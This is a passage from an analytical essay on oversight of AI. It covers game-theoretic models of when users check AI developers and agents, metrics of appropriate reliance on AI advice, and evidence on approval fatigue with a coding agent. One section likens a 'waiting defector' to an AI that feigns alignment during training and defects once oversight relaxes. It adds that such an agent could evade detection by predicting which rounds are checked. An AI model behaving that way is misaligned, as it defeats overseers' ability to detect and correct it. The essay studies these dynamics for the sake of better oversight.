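Checking can also disappear because it has worked. In a population of threshold trusters, everybody cooperates, and a newcomer who cooperates without ever checking earns 50 points instead of 46.3. As others copy the newcomer, checking becomes rare. An unconditional defector can then earn 2 points per round from players who never check.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found such a cycle among three strategies, with populations moving from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. As García and Traulsen note, unconditional cooperators could replace tit-for-tat because the model slightly reduced tit-for-tat's payoff. Threshold trusters also face pressure to stop checking, but it is weaker because stopping would raise their payoff by only 3.7 points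 per game, compared with 12.5 for tit-for-tat.

The amount of cooperation in these models also depends on which strategies the modeller allows. García and Traulsen object that the set of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat is biased because two of the three are cooperative. They found somewhat less cooperation when they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move. The same objection applies to Han and colleagues' model, in which four of the five strategies cooperate in the first round.

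Han and colleagues' model also assumes that a player who switches at random is equally likely to adopt any of the other strategies. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced this assumption with other reasonable ones in two standard models and found less cooperation in both. The levels of cooperation in Han and colleagues' results are therefore less dependable than the explanation for why moderate checking beats constant checking, which follows from the payoffs.

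### Other games, and honest mistakes

Cooperation is especially hard in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) tested the same five strategies in two games where cooperation is easier. In the Snowdrift game, a player would prefer that the other do the work, but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too, and the only risk is that the partner will not.

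Threshold trusters were common in all three games, but they did not always increase cooperation. They increased it most when defecting against a cooperator was very profitable. In the Stag Hunt, they made hardly any difference when players made no mistakes, because players who check are needed only to get cooperation started. After that, unconditional cooperators can safely replace them, since nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. The danger of drifting away from checking therefore depends on how much a partner could gain by exploiting it.

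Perret and colleagues also let players make mistakes, such as defecting when they meant to cooperate. Tit-for-tat "cannot correct mistakes", as Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) write in *Tit-for-tat or Win-stay, Lose-shift?*, because each player retaliates for the other's last retaliation. If each of two players errs in 2% of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 25 rounds on average. A threshold truster who checks a quarter of rounds misses three quarters of these mistakes, so cooperation continues after them.

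In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust-based strategies increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of rounds. They also helped in the Stag Hunt when players made mistakes. When Perret and colleagues reduced the checking rate from 25% to 4%, cooperation rose in the two milder games but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players who wait before defecting have more to gain.

A little evidence suggests that people behave like threshold trusters. Perret and colleagues describe an experiment by Goeschl and Jarke with a repeated trust game in which investors had to pay to see what their partner had done. Investors checked less often than when the information was free, and less often in later rounds than in earlier ones. This fits the strategy, although people may also check less late in the game because few rounds are left.

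In Perret and colleagues' model, θ and p are fixed, so players cannot learn to check more after many partners cheat them. A truster who discovers a defection also never trusts that partner again. Under this rule, an engineer whose contractor makes one honest mistake after a year of good work would have to check everything the contractor does from then on, which few people would consider sensible.

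### Users and AI developers

In both models, the two players have the same choices, which is rarely true of an overseer and a supervised agent. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the players different roles. Users decide whether to adopt an AI product and how often to check it. Developers decide whether to make it safe, which costs them an extra c per round. Players copy others in the same role.

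A user gains 4 points per round from a safe product, and a developer earns 4 points, before costs, for each round in which somebody uses its product. An unsafe product gives the user μ (mu) times the normal benefit. In the main simulations μ is −0.2, so the user loses 0.8 points per round. The developer of an unsafe product loses v points as a penalty for each round in which somebody uses it, whether or not the user checks. The penalty is best understood as an average, so a 10% chance of a 5-point fine counts as 0.5.

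Besides users who always adopt and users who never do, the model includes tit-for-tat users, who check every round and stop using a product if they find it unsafe. Threshold trusters begin the same way, but after three safe rounds they check only a quarter of the time. Threshold distrusters stay away from a product after three unsafe rounds and check only a quarter of the time whether it has improved.

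The table gives the average points per round over ten rounds when safety costs 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 and a check costs 0.5.

| User's strategy | User with a safe product | User with an unsafe product | Developer, if safe | Developer, if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never checks | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
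| Threshold truster | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Threshold distruster | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

If users never check, a developer earns 4 − c each round from a safe product and 4 − v from an unsafe one, so the safe product earns more only if the penalty v is greater than c. Here v is too small, and the unsafe product earns 0.4 points more each round. If users do check, an unsafe developer loses them after one round and earns 3.9 points once instead of ten times. The safe product then earns more in total, even though the penalty is small.

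Only some users need to check to make a safe product the better choice for the developer. If a share s of users check and the rest adopt without checking, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 − 3.51s points on average, which is less than the 3.5 points from a safe product once s exceeds about 11%. The other 89% of users are then protected without having to check.

That protection wears away the same way cooperation does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Once all developers are safe, users who never check earn 4 points, threshold trusters 3.76 and tit-for-tat users 3.5. Users copy those who earn most, so the share who check falls below 11%, and unsafe products become profitable again. If v were greater than c, unsafe products would stay unprofitable even if all users stopped checking.

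### Three stable outcomes and a cycle

Bashir and colleagues find three simple states that can persist once a population has reached them.

| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts | Unsafe products do users more harm than good (μ < 0) |
| Developers are unsafe and everybody adopts | Unsafe products are still better than none (μ > 0), and v is less than c |
| Developers are safe and everybody adopts | v is greater than c |

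When unsafe products are harmful and the penalty is large, a population can end up in either the best state or the one in which nobody adopts, depending on where it starts. The second state persists because a developer who switched to safe products would pay for safety but have no customers, and a user who tried a product would be harmed. The penalty has no effect there because it applies only to products that somebody uses.

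Bashir and colleagues argue that users must not trust developers completely. But in the safe state of their model, users never check, and the penalty alone keeps developers behaving safely. Users' checks still affect how a population reaches that state and what happens when the penalty is too small to sustain it.

They simulated this last case with c = 0.5 and v = 0.1, starting with equal numbers of every strategy. When each check reduced a user's payoff only slightly, threshold distrusters became the most common users and all developers became safe. When each check reduced the payoff by 0.5 points, the population cycled. Users stopped checking while products were safe, developers then became unsafe, and users started checking again. When each check reduced the payoff by 1 point, users first adopted without checking, developers exploited them, and the population ended with unsafe products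 that nobody used.

Bashir and colleagues connect the cycles with a mixture of users who always adopt and users who never do, but that mixture can exist only if v is at least c. A better explanation is a balance between blind adopters and users who check. Bashir and colleagues rule out this balance, but their reason holds only when μ is positive, and μ is negative in this simulation. At the balance point, 11% of users are threshold distrusters, 51% of developers are unsafe, and neither users nor developers gain by changing. A population that starts elsewhere circles around this point.

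As in the inspection game, the share of users who check depends on the developers' costs, and the share of unsafe developers depends on the users' costs. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 would reduce the share of users who check from 11% to 6% without making developers any safer. If a check cost 0.1 instead of 0.5, threshold trusters would replace the distrusters, and only 7% of developers would be unsafe at the balance point. Lowering the cost of a check therefore reduces the share of unsafe developers more than raising the penalty does, until the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

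### Learning by trial and error

Bashir and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 users and 100 developers who learn from their own experience instead of copying others. Each player estimates what every strategy earns and, after each game, corrects the estimate by a fraction of its difference from the result. This fraction is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, an estimate of 3 points rises to 3.05 after a result of 4. Players choose the strategy with the highest estimate, except that 1% of the time they pick one at random. The penalty was again 0.1 and the cost of safety was 0.5.

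Developers were much slower to become unsafe than in the copying model. When each check reduced a user's payoff by 1 point, a quarter of what users gain from a safe product, more users adopted blindly, but enough threshold trusters remained to keep most developers safe. At 1.5 points, more developers switched to unsafe products. At 2 points, both tit-for-tat users and threshold trusters soon vanished, leaving unsafe products that no one used.

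When players picked a strategy at random 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2 points. Three of the five user strategies involve checking, so random choice alone kept at least 6% of users checking, more than half of the 11% needed. With faster learning, at a rate of 0.2, users discovered sooner that checking safe products wasted money, and all developers became unsafe at a cost of 1.5 points. An organisation could use the same protection deliberately by regularly requiring a few randomly chosen staff to check an AI product's work.

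### Imperfect checks and changing developers

Some of these results depend on the model deducting points for checks even after the user has stopped using the product. A tit-for-tat user who finds a product unsafe stops using it after one round but keeps checking it for the other nine. If each check takes away 1 point, this user averages −1.08 points per round, which is worse than the −0.8 of a user who never checks and is harmed in every round. If the checks stopped when the user left, the average would be −0.18. The later checks serve no purpose, because the developer is either safe or unsafe for the whole game and the product cannot improve. The model therefore understates the value of checking. Han and colleagues' model has the same feature. In it, a threshold truster who meets a waiting defector loses 4 points from being exploited and another 10.75 from checking the partner afterwards.

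All three models also make checking look more effective than it is, because they assume that a check always gives the right answer. If checks detected an unsafe product only 10% of the time, an unsafe developer would keep a user who checks every round for an average of 6.5 of the ten rounds, and the share of such users needed to keep developers' products safe would rise from 11% to 29%. False alarms also do damage. If 5% of checks wrongly reported a defection, a tit-for-tat player would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 rounds with an honest partner, compared with about 53% for a threshold truster, who checks less.

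The harm must also be visible as soon as it happens. If users needed nine rounds to discover that a product was unsafe, its developer would earn 3.51 points per round from them, slightly more than from a safe product, even if every user checked every time. Faults in invoice code may show up within a month, but a security flaw might stay hidden until long after the engineer has stopped checking.

Developers in Bashir and colleagues' model cannot switch between safe and unsafe products during a game, which is the model's most important omission for AI oversight. It therefore has no developer like Han and colleagues' waiting defector. Suppose a developer offered a safe product for three rounds and an unsafe one afterwards. Over ten rounds, it would earn about 24 points if all users were threshold trusters and 37.8 if none ever checked, compared with 35 for staying safe. About 20% of users would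 have to be threshold trusters to deter it, nearly twice the share needed to deter a developer that is unsafe from the start.

Perret and colleagues compare the waiting defector to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues different goals once they relax their oversight. The models may understate this danger, because their waiting defector cannot tell which rounds its partner will check. If it could, it would cooperate in those rounds and defect in the rest. With Han and colleagues' default settings, it would defect in about 35 of the 50 rounds, and the threshold truster would record only cooperation.

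## Appropriate reliance on an AI's advice

The engineer can also use an AI as an adviser. Suppose she and a second program each review changes to the invoice code and classify every change as safe or faulty. She makes the final decision, so she has to choose whenever their answers differ.

Many researchers define over-reliance as following wrong advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as avoiding both. People can apply these definitions only once they know the right answer. A more useful definition of appropriate reliance is following the advice when, and only when, that is the better choice given the information available at the time. A person then over-relies if she follows the advice when her own answer was the better choice on that information, and under-relies if she keeps her own answer when the advice was the better choice.

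Both definitions concern behavior rather than feelings, so questionnaires are a weak substitute for observing decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much they agreed with its advice.

### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose the engineer and the AI each classify the same 100 changes.

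| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer right | 60 | 10 |
| Engineer wrong | 20 | 10 |

On her own, she is right on 70 changes, and the AI is right on 80. They disagree on 30, and the AI is right on 20 of those.

If she never looks at the AI's answers, her own will still match 60 of its 80 correct answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. Counting matches would suggest that she accepted 75% of the correct advice and half of the wrong advice, although she saw none of it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, reports an under-reliance rate for a control group that saw no AI suggestions. That rate is only the group's error rate on questions the AI answered correctly.

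The rate of agreement also doesn't show how well she chooses when to follow the AI. If she follows it in 20 of the 30 disagreements, her final answers match its answers in 90 cases, whichever 20 she picks. If she picks exactly the 20 in which the AI is right, she gets all 30 disagreements right, for a total of 90 correct answers. If she picks at random, she gets about 17 of the disagreements right, for a total of about 77. If she picks as badly as possible, she gets only 10 right, for a total of 70. Always following the AI would give her 20 of the disagreements and a total of 80, which is better than picking at random.

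Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions can even give contradictory results. The engineer who picks at random scores about 77, while the AI alone scores 80, so she seems to rely on it too little. But nearly 17 of her roughly 23 errors come from accepting wrong AI answers, so she also seems to rely on it too much. Her real problem is that she can't tell which of the AI's answers to accept.

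### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues define reliance only for cases in which the person and the AI give different answers. The reliance level, γ (gamma), is

γ = P(final answer is the AI's, given that the two answers differ)

They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, judges correctly how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. The ideal decision-maker has to pick one of the two answers, so it also gets wrong the 10 changes that both the engineer and the AI got wrong.

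Suppose the engineer follows the AI in 24 of the 30 disagreements, and the AI is right in 18 of those 24. She keeps her own correct answer in 4 others, so she gets 22 disagreements right. If the ideal decision-maker can always tell which answer is right, the framework gives these scores:

| Score | Meaning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| R₀, the rational baseline | Always using the person or always using the AI, whichever is better | 80 |
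| R, the rational benchmark | The ideal decision-maker | 90 |
| Rᵐ | The ideal decision-maker, if it had to follow the AI as often as the engineer does | 86 |
| B | The engineer herself | 82 |

The framework then divides what she loses, compared with the ideal, into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀)

The first is the loss from following the AI at the wrong rate, and the second is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Here each is 4/10, or 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 is her improvement over the AI alone.

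The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so Guo and colleagues would call 67% the appropriate reliance level. The engineer's level is 80%, which counts as over-reliance, but she still does better than the AI alone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that people can rely on an AI inappropriately and still improve on its accuracy.

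Guo and colleagues measure losses by payoff because relying on the AI too much or too little doesn't always reduce the payoff. If the person's answers and the AI's were equally uninformative, for example, every level of reliance would yield the same payoff.

The result depends heavily on what the ideal decision-maker can know. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a change affects domestic or foreign invoices, and the AI is right in 16 of the 18 domestic disagreements but 4 of the 12 foreign ones. The best policy is to follow the AI on domestic invoices and ignore it on foreign ones. This resolves 16 + 8 = 24 of the 30 disagreements correctly, so the benchmark is 84 instead of 90.

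The engineer's score of 82 equals the expected score from following the AI on every domestic disagreement and on a random half of the foreign ones. Given her reliance level, she could not have used the clue any better, so her discrimination loss is zero and her reliance loss is (84 − 82)/4, or 0.5. Half of her loss came from poor discernment under the first benchmark, but under the second all of it comes from following the AI too often, which she can fix by ignoring it on foreign invoices.

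The "appropriate" level of reliance may also be wrong for someone who is worse than the ideal decision-maker at judging when to follow the AI. An engineer who follows the AI in a random two thirds of disagreements matches the first benchmark's level exactly, so her reliance loss is zero. But if she can't learn to tell when the AI is right, she would get about 3 more answers correct by following it every time. Guo and colleagues accept that, in practice, trying to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

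### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Lai and Tan had concluded that people did better with more help from the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did worse than the AI alone in almost every condition, and that even an ideal decision-maker would gain very little from adding people's judgements to the AI's. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and an AI can do better together than either does alone.

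In one comparison, telling people the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as highlighting the words behind its answer, but a smaller discrimination loss. This is a little surprising, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review. Perhaps it helped people decide how sure they had to be of their own answer before overruling the AI.

Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either did alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement, and the researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. A reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but this accounted for very little of the gap between their performance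 and the ideal. Most of the gap came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped them very little.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction with the case, and the other made a prediction before seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found a lower reliance loss in the group that predicted first, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

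These results depend on estimates of the benchmark, because nearly every case in such data is unique and nobody can observe how often the AI is right in cases exactly like it. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the recorded outcome of each case as if the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen it. This gives an upper bound on the benchmark, like the 90 in the example, and can make people's discernment look worse than it is. They also calculated a lower bound, closer to the 84 in the example, by grouping similar cases.

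They report that the lower bound supports all their conclusions, including the large discrimination loss on the LSAT questions. The re-arrest result is less secure, because in their description of the lower-bound check, the other group, which saw the AI's prediction straight away, has the smaller reliance loss.

### Other measures in use

Researchers have not settled on a measure of appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a rate of over-reliance, and 8 a rate of under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer.

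About half of the experiments used two measures that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, among those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which she keeps her own answer, among those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. Like Guo and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

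The table applies these measures to five ways of using the AI in the example.

| Way of using the AI | Agreement with the AI | Switches, as a share of disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Follows it in a random two thirds of disagreements | 90% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 77 |
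| Follows it in 24 disagreements, 18 of them rightly | 94% | 80% | 90% | 40% | 82 |
| Always picks the right answer | 90% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 90 |

Agreement and switching can't distinguish the third row from the fifth, but RAIR and RSR can. If someone follows the AI at random, RAIR and RSR add up to 100% no matter how often they follow it. A higher total suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad, and the engineer in the fourth row reaches 130%.

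RAIR and RSR don't show how much each kind of mistake matters. In the example, raising RAIR by 10 percentage points would give the engineer two more correct answers, but raising RSR by 10 points would give her only one, because the AI is right in twice as many disagreements as she is. Guo and colleagues' losses take this into account.

A person can also rely on an AI well and still get poor results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know whether the AI is right, accept its answer when it is, and classify the image themselves when it is not. Avery is 80% accurate alone and reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with the AI. Blake is 50% accurate alone and reaches only 55% with the AI, although he uses it just as well as Avery does.

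Even a single term, such as "over-reliance rate", can refer to different quantities. The engineer in the fourth row changes a correct answer to a wrong one 6 times. That is 60% of the 10 cases in which only she was right, about 9% of the 70 cases in which she was right at first, and 20% of all 30 disagreements, which is how the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix calculates it. If the 10 shared errors also count as following wrong advice, as they do in what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, her over-reliance rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%. A reader can't compare rates from two experiments without checking what each one divides by.

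Some researchers use accuracy as the measure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which 240 people received an AI's assessments of priced listings, counts reliance as appropriate whenever the final decision is correct. This definition is consistent in a yes-or-no task, where the only ways to be correct are to follow right advice or reject wrong advice. But accuracy can rise without people getting any better at telling right advice from wrong. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10. Someone who follows it in a random half of cases and overrides it in the rest is right 50% of the time. Following it in a random 70% raises this to 58%. The experiment with listings can detect such a rise because it also counts the two kinds of correct decision and the two kinds of error separately.

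Most of these measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review included this step. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't include it, and that people may cling to their first answer. To meet this requirement, the engineer could record her own verdict on each change before opening the AI's, but this might change how she uses the advice.

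### When AI systems agree with each other

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with advice from more than one AI system. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. The study concludes that under-reliance was the larger problem, but the two percentages have different denominators. The second denominator includes cases where the AI systems were also right and so could not have misled the team, which lowers the percentage.

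The rates changed sharply when one source seemed to confirm another. When one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had been right were misled in more than 10% of cases.

Agreement between AI systems is often a reasonable sign that they are right, but a team needs to know how often the systems make the same mistakes before deciding how much weight to give that agreement. If two systems are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they are right in about 94% of the cases in which they agree (0.64/0.68). If they always make the same errors, they are right in only 80% of those cases, the same as either system alone.

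Skill at answering questions did not make a team good at using the AI systems. Some strong teams rejected too much correct advice, some weak teams accepted too much wrong advice, and teams in the middle best balanced these two errors.

Most of the wider evidence comes from novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. About a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. An experienced engineer may be much better at spotting a bad classification than someone hired online for an hour.

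### Unknown payoffs and unknown answers

One objection to Guo and colleagues' framework is that its benchmark requires a known payoff. The example counts every error the same, but deploying a faulty change costs the engineer $600, while reworking a safe one wastes an hour worth $60.

Suppose that in 15 of the disagreements the AI classifies the change as safe, and is right in 12. In the other 15 it classifies the change as faulty, and is right in 8. If she has no other information and wants as many correct answers as possible, she should always follow the AI. She then gets 20 disagreements right, but deploys 3 faulty changes and reworks 7 safe ones, at a cost of $2,220. If she follows the AI only when it classifies a change as faulty, she gets 11 right, but she deploys no faulty changes and reworks 19 safe ones, at a cost of $1,140. The appropriate reliance level therefore drops from 100%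 to 50% when her payoff depends on cost rather than the number of correct answers.

A defender of the framework can reply that every measure of appropriate reliance assumes some payoff, and that the framework at least makes this assumption explicit. Counting correct answers, for example, assumes all errors are equally bad. If the engineer is unsure of the costs, she can repeat the calculation with several values. In this example, following the AI's "safe" verdicts is worthwhile only if a faulty deployment costs less than four times as much as needless rework.

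A harder objection is that some questions have no known right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that this is often true of text and other material that generative AI produces, and that most existing measures come from tasks with a fixed answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about personal and moral advice. Researchers can sometimes check parts of the task for correctness, such as the factual claims in a report. For the rest, they can measure how often people follow the advice but not whether following it is right.

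The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's. If the engineer estimates that a repair will take 10 hours and the AI's estimate is 20, she may settle on 15. Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

### Sound decisions that turn out badly

Fok and Weld argue against judging reliance by how a decision turns out. They ask whether seeing the best doctor in the world was inappropriate if the treatment happened to fail. They also imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, judging by outcomes makes following the advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

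They prefer to judge the person's strategy, which is sound if she follows whichever she should expect to do better, herself or the AI. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, she should follow the AI when unsure, even in the rare case when it turns out to be wrong. She can also use the details of the case to judge who is likely to do better. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to go wrong there.

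Guo and colleagues build this idea into their framework, since their ideal decision-maker maximises the expected payoff. However, their upper bound partly brings back the original problem. If the two loan applications differed in some trivial detail, such as a reference number, each would count as unique, and the upper bound would be calculated as if the ideal decision-maker could foresee the default. Grouping similar cases avoids this, but someone has to decide which cases are similar.

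For the engineer, grouping means judging her policy across all foreign invoices together. She was right in 8 of the 12 foreign disagreements, so keeping her own answer looks like a sound policy for all 12, including the 4 in which the AI was right. But 12 cases is a small sample. If she and the AI were equally good at foreign invoices, she would still be right in at least 8 of 12 disagreements about 19% of the time.

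## Whether the amount of checking reveals trust

The anti-monitoring account defines trust as reduced monitoring. Bashir and colleagues see an advantage in this definition because researchers can easily assess trust by observing whether one party monitors the other, for example whether a user verifies a language model's answers. If users verify fewer answers than they did last year, it seems to follow that they trust the model more.

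Under Loi and colleagues' axioms, an overseer who monitors less trusts more if her perceived reliability function and the context stay the same. A record of her checks contains neither, so the axioms do not support inferring her trust from the amount of checking alone.

Suppose the engineer used to read every change the coding agent made and now deploys the changes unread. When she was still reading them, she thought that 2.5% were faulty, a fault would cost her $2,000, and she caught 80% of faults. Reading a change therefore saved her an average of $40 and took $30 worth of her time. Any one of these developments could have made her stop:

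| What changed | Average saving from reading | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| She now thinks only 1.5% of changes are faulty | $24 | $30 |
| A backup halves the possible loss | $20 | $30 |
| She is tired and catches only 40% of faults | $20 | $30 |
| Another project makes her time more valuable | $40 | $50 |
| Her manager tells her to stop | $40 | $30 |

Her opinion of the agent improved only in the first case, but the log of her checks looks the same in all five. Even the first case isn't evidence of trust for someone who thinks trust is more than confidence, because her new estimate fully explains why she stopped checking.

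Frequent checking is just as ambiguous. A new user who thinks highly of an agent may still read everything it does because she wants to learn what it can do.

### What an experiment would have to hold fixed

To isolate trust, an experimenter would give everyone the same agent and the same tasks, with the same gain, possible loss, competing work and rules. Each check would have to take the same resources and be equally accurate for everyone. Participants would also have to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed at several levels of monitoring, because the anti-monitoring account depends on the whole function p(m).

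Suppose participants lose $2 whenever they accept a faulty answer from an agent, and can pay 10 cents for a check that always finds a fault. Checking saves money on average if more than 5% of answers are faulty. A participant who thinks 10% are faulty and still does not check accepts an average loss of 20 cents to save 10 cents. Her confidence in the answers cannot explain that choice. Trust might, but so might laziness or a taste for risk. The experimenter could test for these by offering her the same choice about balls drawn from an urn in which 10% are faulty. If she pays to check the balls but not the agent's answers, her reason has something to do with the agent.

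In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022), Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues knew of no user study that had applied the models for calculating trust from planned monitoring and stakes. Co-author Andrea Ferrario helped develop the anti-monitoring measure. The experiments the paper discusses typically last a single session and involve no real risk, and people's behavior often doesn't match their questionnaire answers.

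They also doubt that a questionnaire score means much by itself. Without a model that links trust to risk and reliability, nobody can say what a 5 on a seven-point scale means, or whether the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. They adapt an example from Chiou and Lee, asking how to compare the same level of trust in an autonomous car when one journey ends in a delay and another in a passenger's death.

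### Complacency in the cockpit

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had already studied a version of this problem. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared how well people noticed an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant and when it varied. After about 20 minutes, people supervising the constant system were substantially worse at noticing failures. The researchers called this "complacency" and regarded their results as the first evidence that it affects performance. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

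A steady system may well have made people more confident, but confidence was not enough to produce the poor detection, which appeared only when they had other tasks to do. In the terms of the checking rule, those tasks meant that people gave up more by looking at the automation.

Someone can also miss failures without having looked too rarely. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection from 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. An operator with several instruments has to divide her attention between them. If she can look at one gauge only once every 30 seconds, and a warning on it lasts 10 seconds, she will miss two thirds of the warnings.

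*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models how people in a flight simulation should divide their attention. The best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain if they were growing complacent.

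### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people answer these requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

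Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. An automated classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

Each of these requests needed an answer, so monitoring would look constant throughout the session in a log of approvals. But d, the chance that a check catches a failure, fell. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

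Rising confidence would produce the same decline. After 50 harmless requests, someone who started with a uniform prior would put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/52, or about 2%. Anthropic reports no estimates of this kind from the testers, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of fatigue and confidence. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code, and those who got through 50 requests may have been people who click quickly. Anthropic was also making a case for its classifier. The experiment is still good evidence that a person can approve every action and check almost none of them.

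Anthropic announced that from 14 August the classifier would replace most requests for permission in new sessions on several of its plans. A user who had never changed the settings would approve far fewer actions by hand, whatever she thought of the agent. An observer who inferred her trust from her approvals would conclude that it rose sharply on the day the company changed the default.

Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of an agent's requests to run a command or change a file but reject 39% of the plans it presents. It is hard to name a single level of trust that would predict both figures. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A user who rejects a plan may simply prefer a different approach.

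### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that trust builds up steadily. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users therefore appear to trust the agent more than new users do if trust is measured by approvals, but less if it is measured by interruptions.

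Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Someone who approves each action in advance can refuse a bad one, so she rarely has to interrupt the agent, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt when it goes wrong.

This change of method could account for the whole increase. Suppose new and experienced users alike interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they do not. If sessions are equally long, new users will interrupt 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5% of turns and experienced users 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9%. Anthropic does not report the rates for each mode, so this explanation is only a possibility, and a gap between 1% and 21% would be large.

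Loi and colleagues' definition of monitoring covers both checking and stepping in, so in principle a single scale could measure the total time spent on both. Suppose a new user answers 60 requests in an hour, spending five seconds on each, or five minutes in total. One experienced user lets the agent run and watches it for ten minutes, while another goes to lunch. Both experienced users count as approving everything automatically, although one monitors for twice as long as the new user and the other doesn't monitor at all. A researcher would need to know how long each of them watched to place them on the scale, and counts of approvals and interruptions don't include that information.

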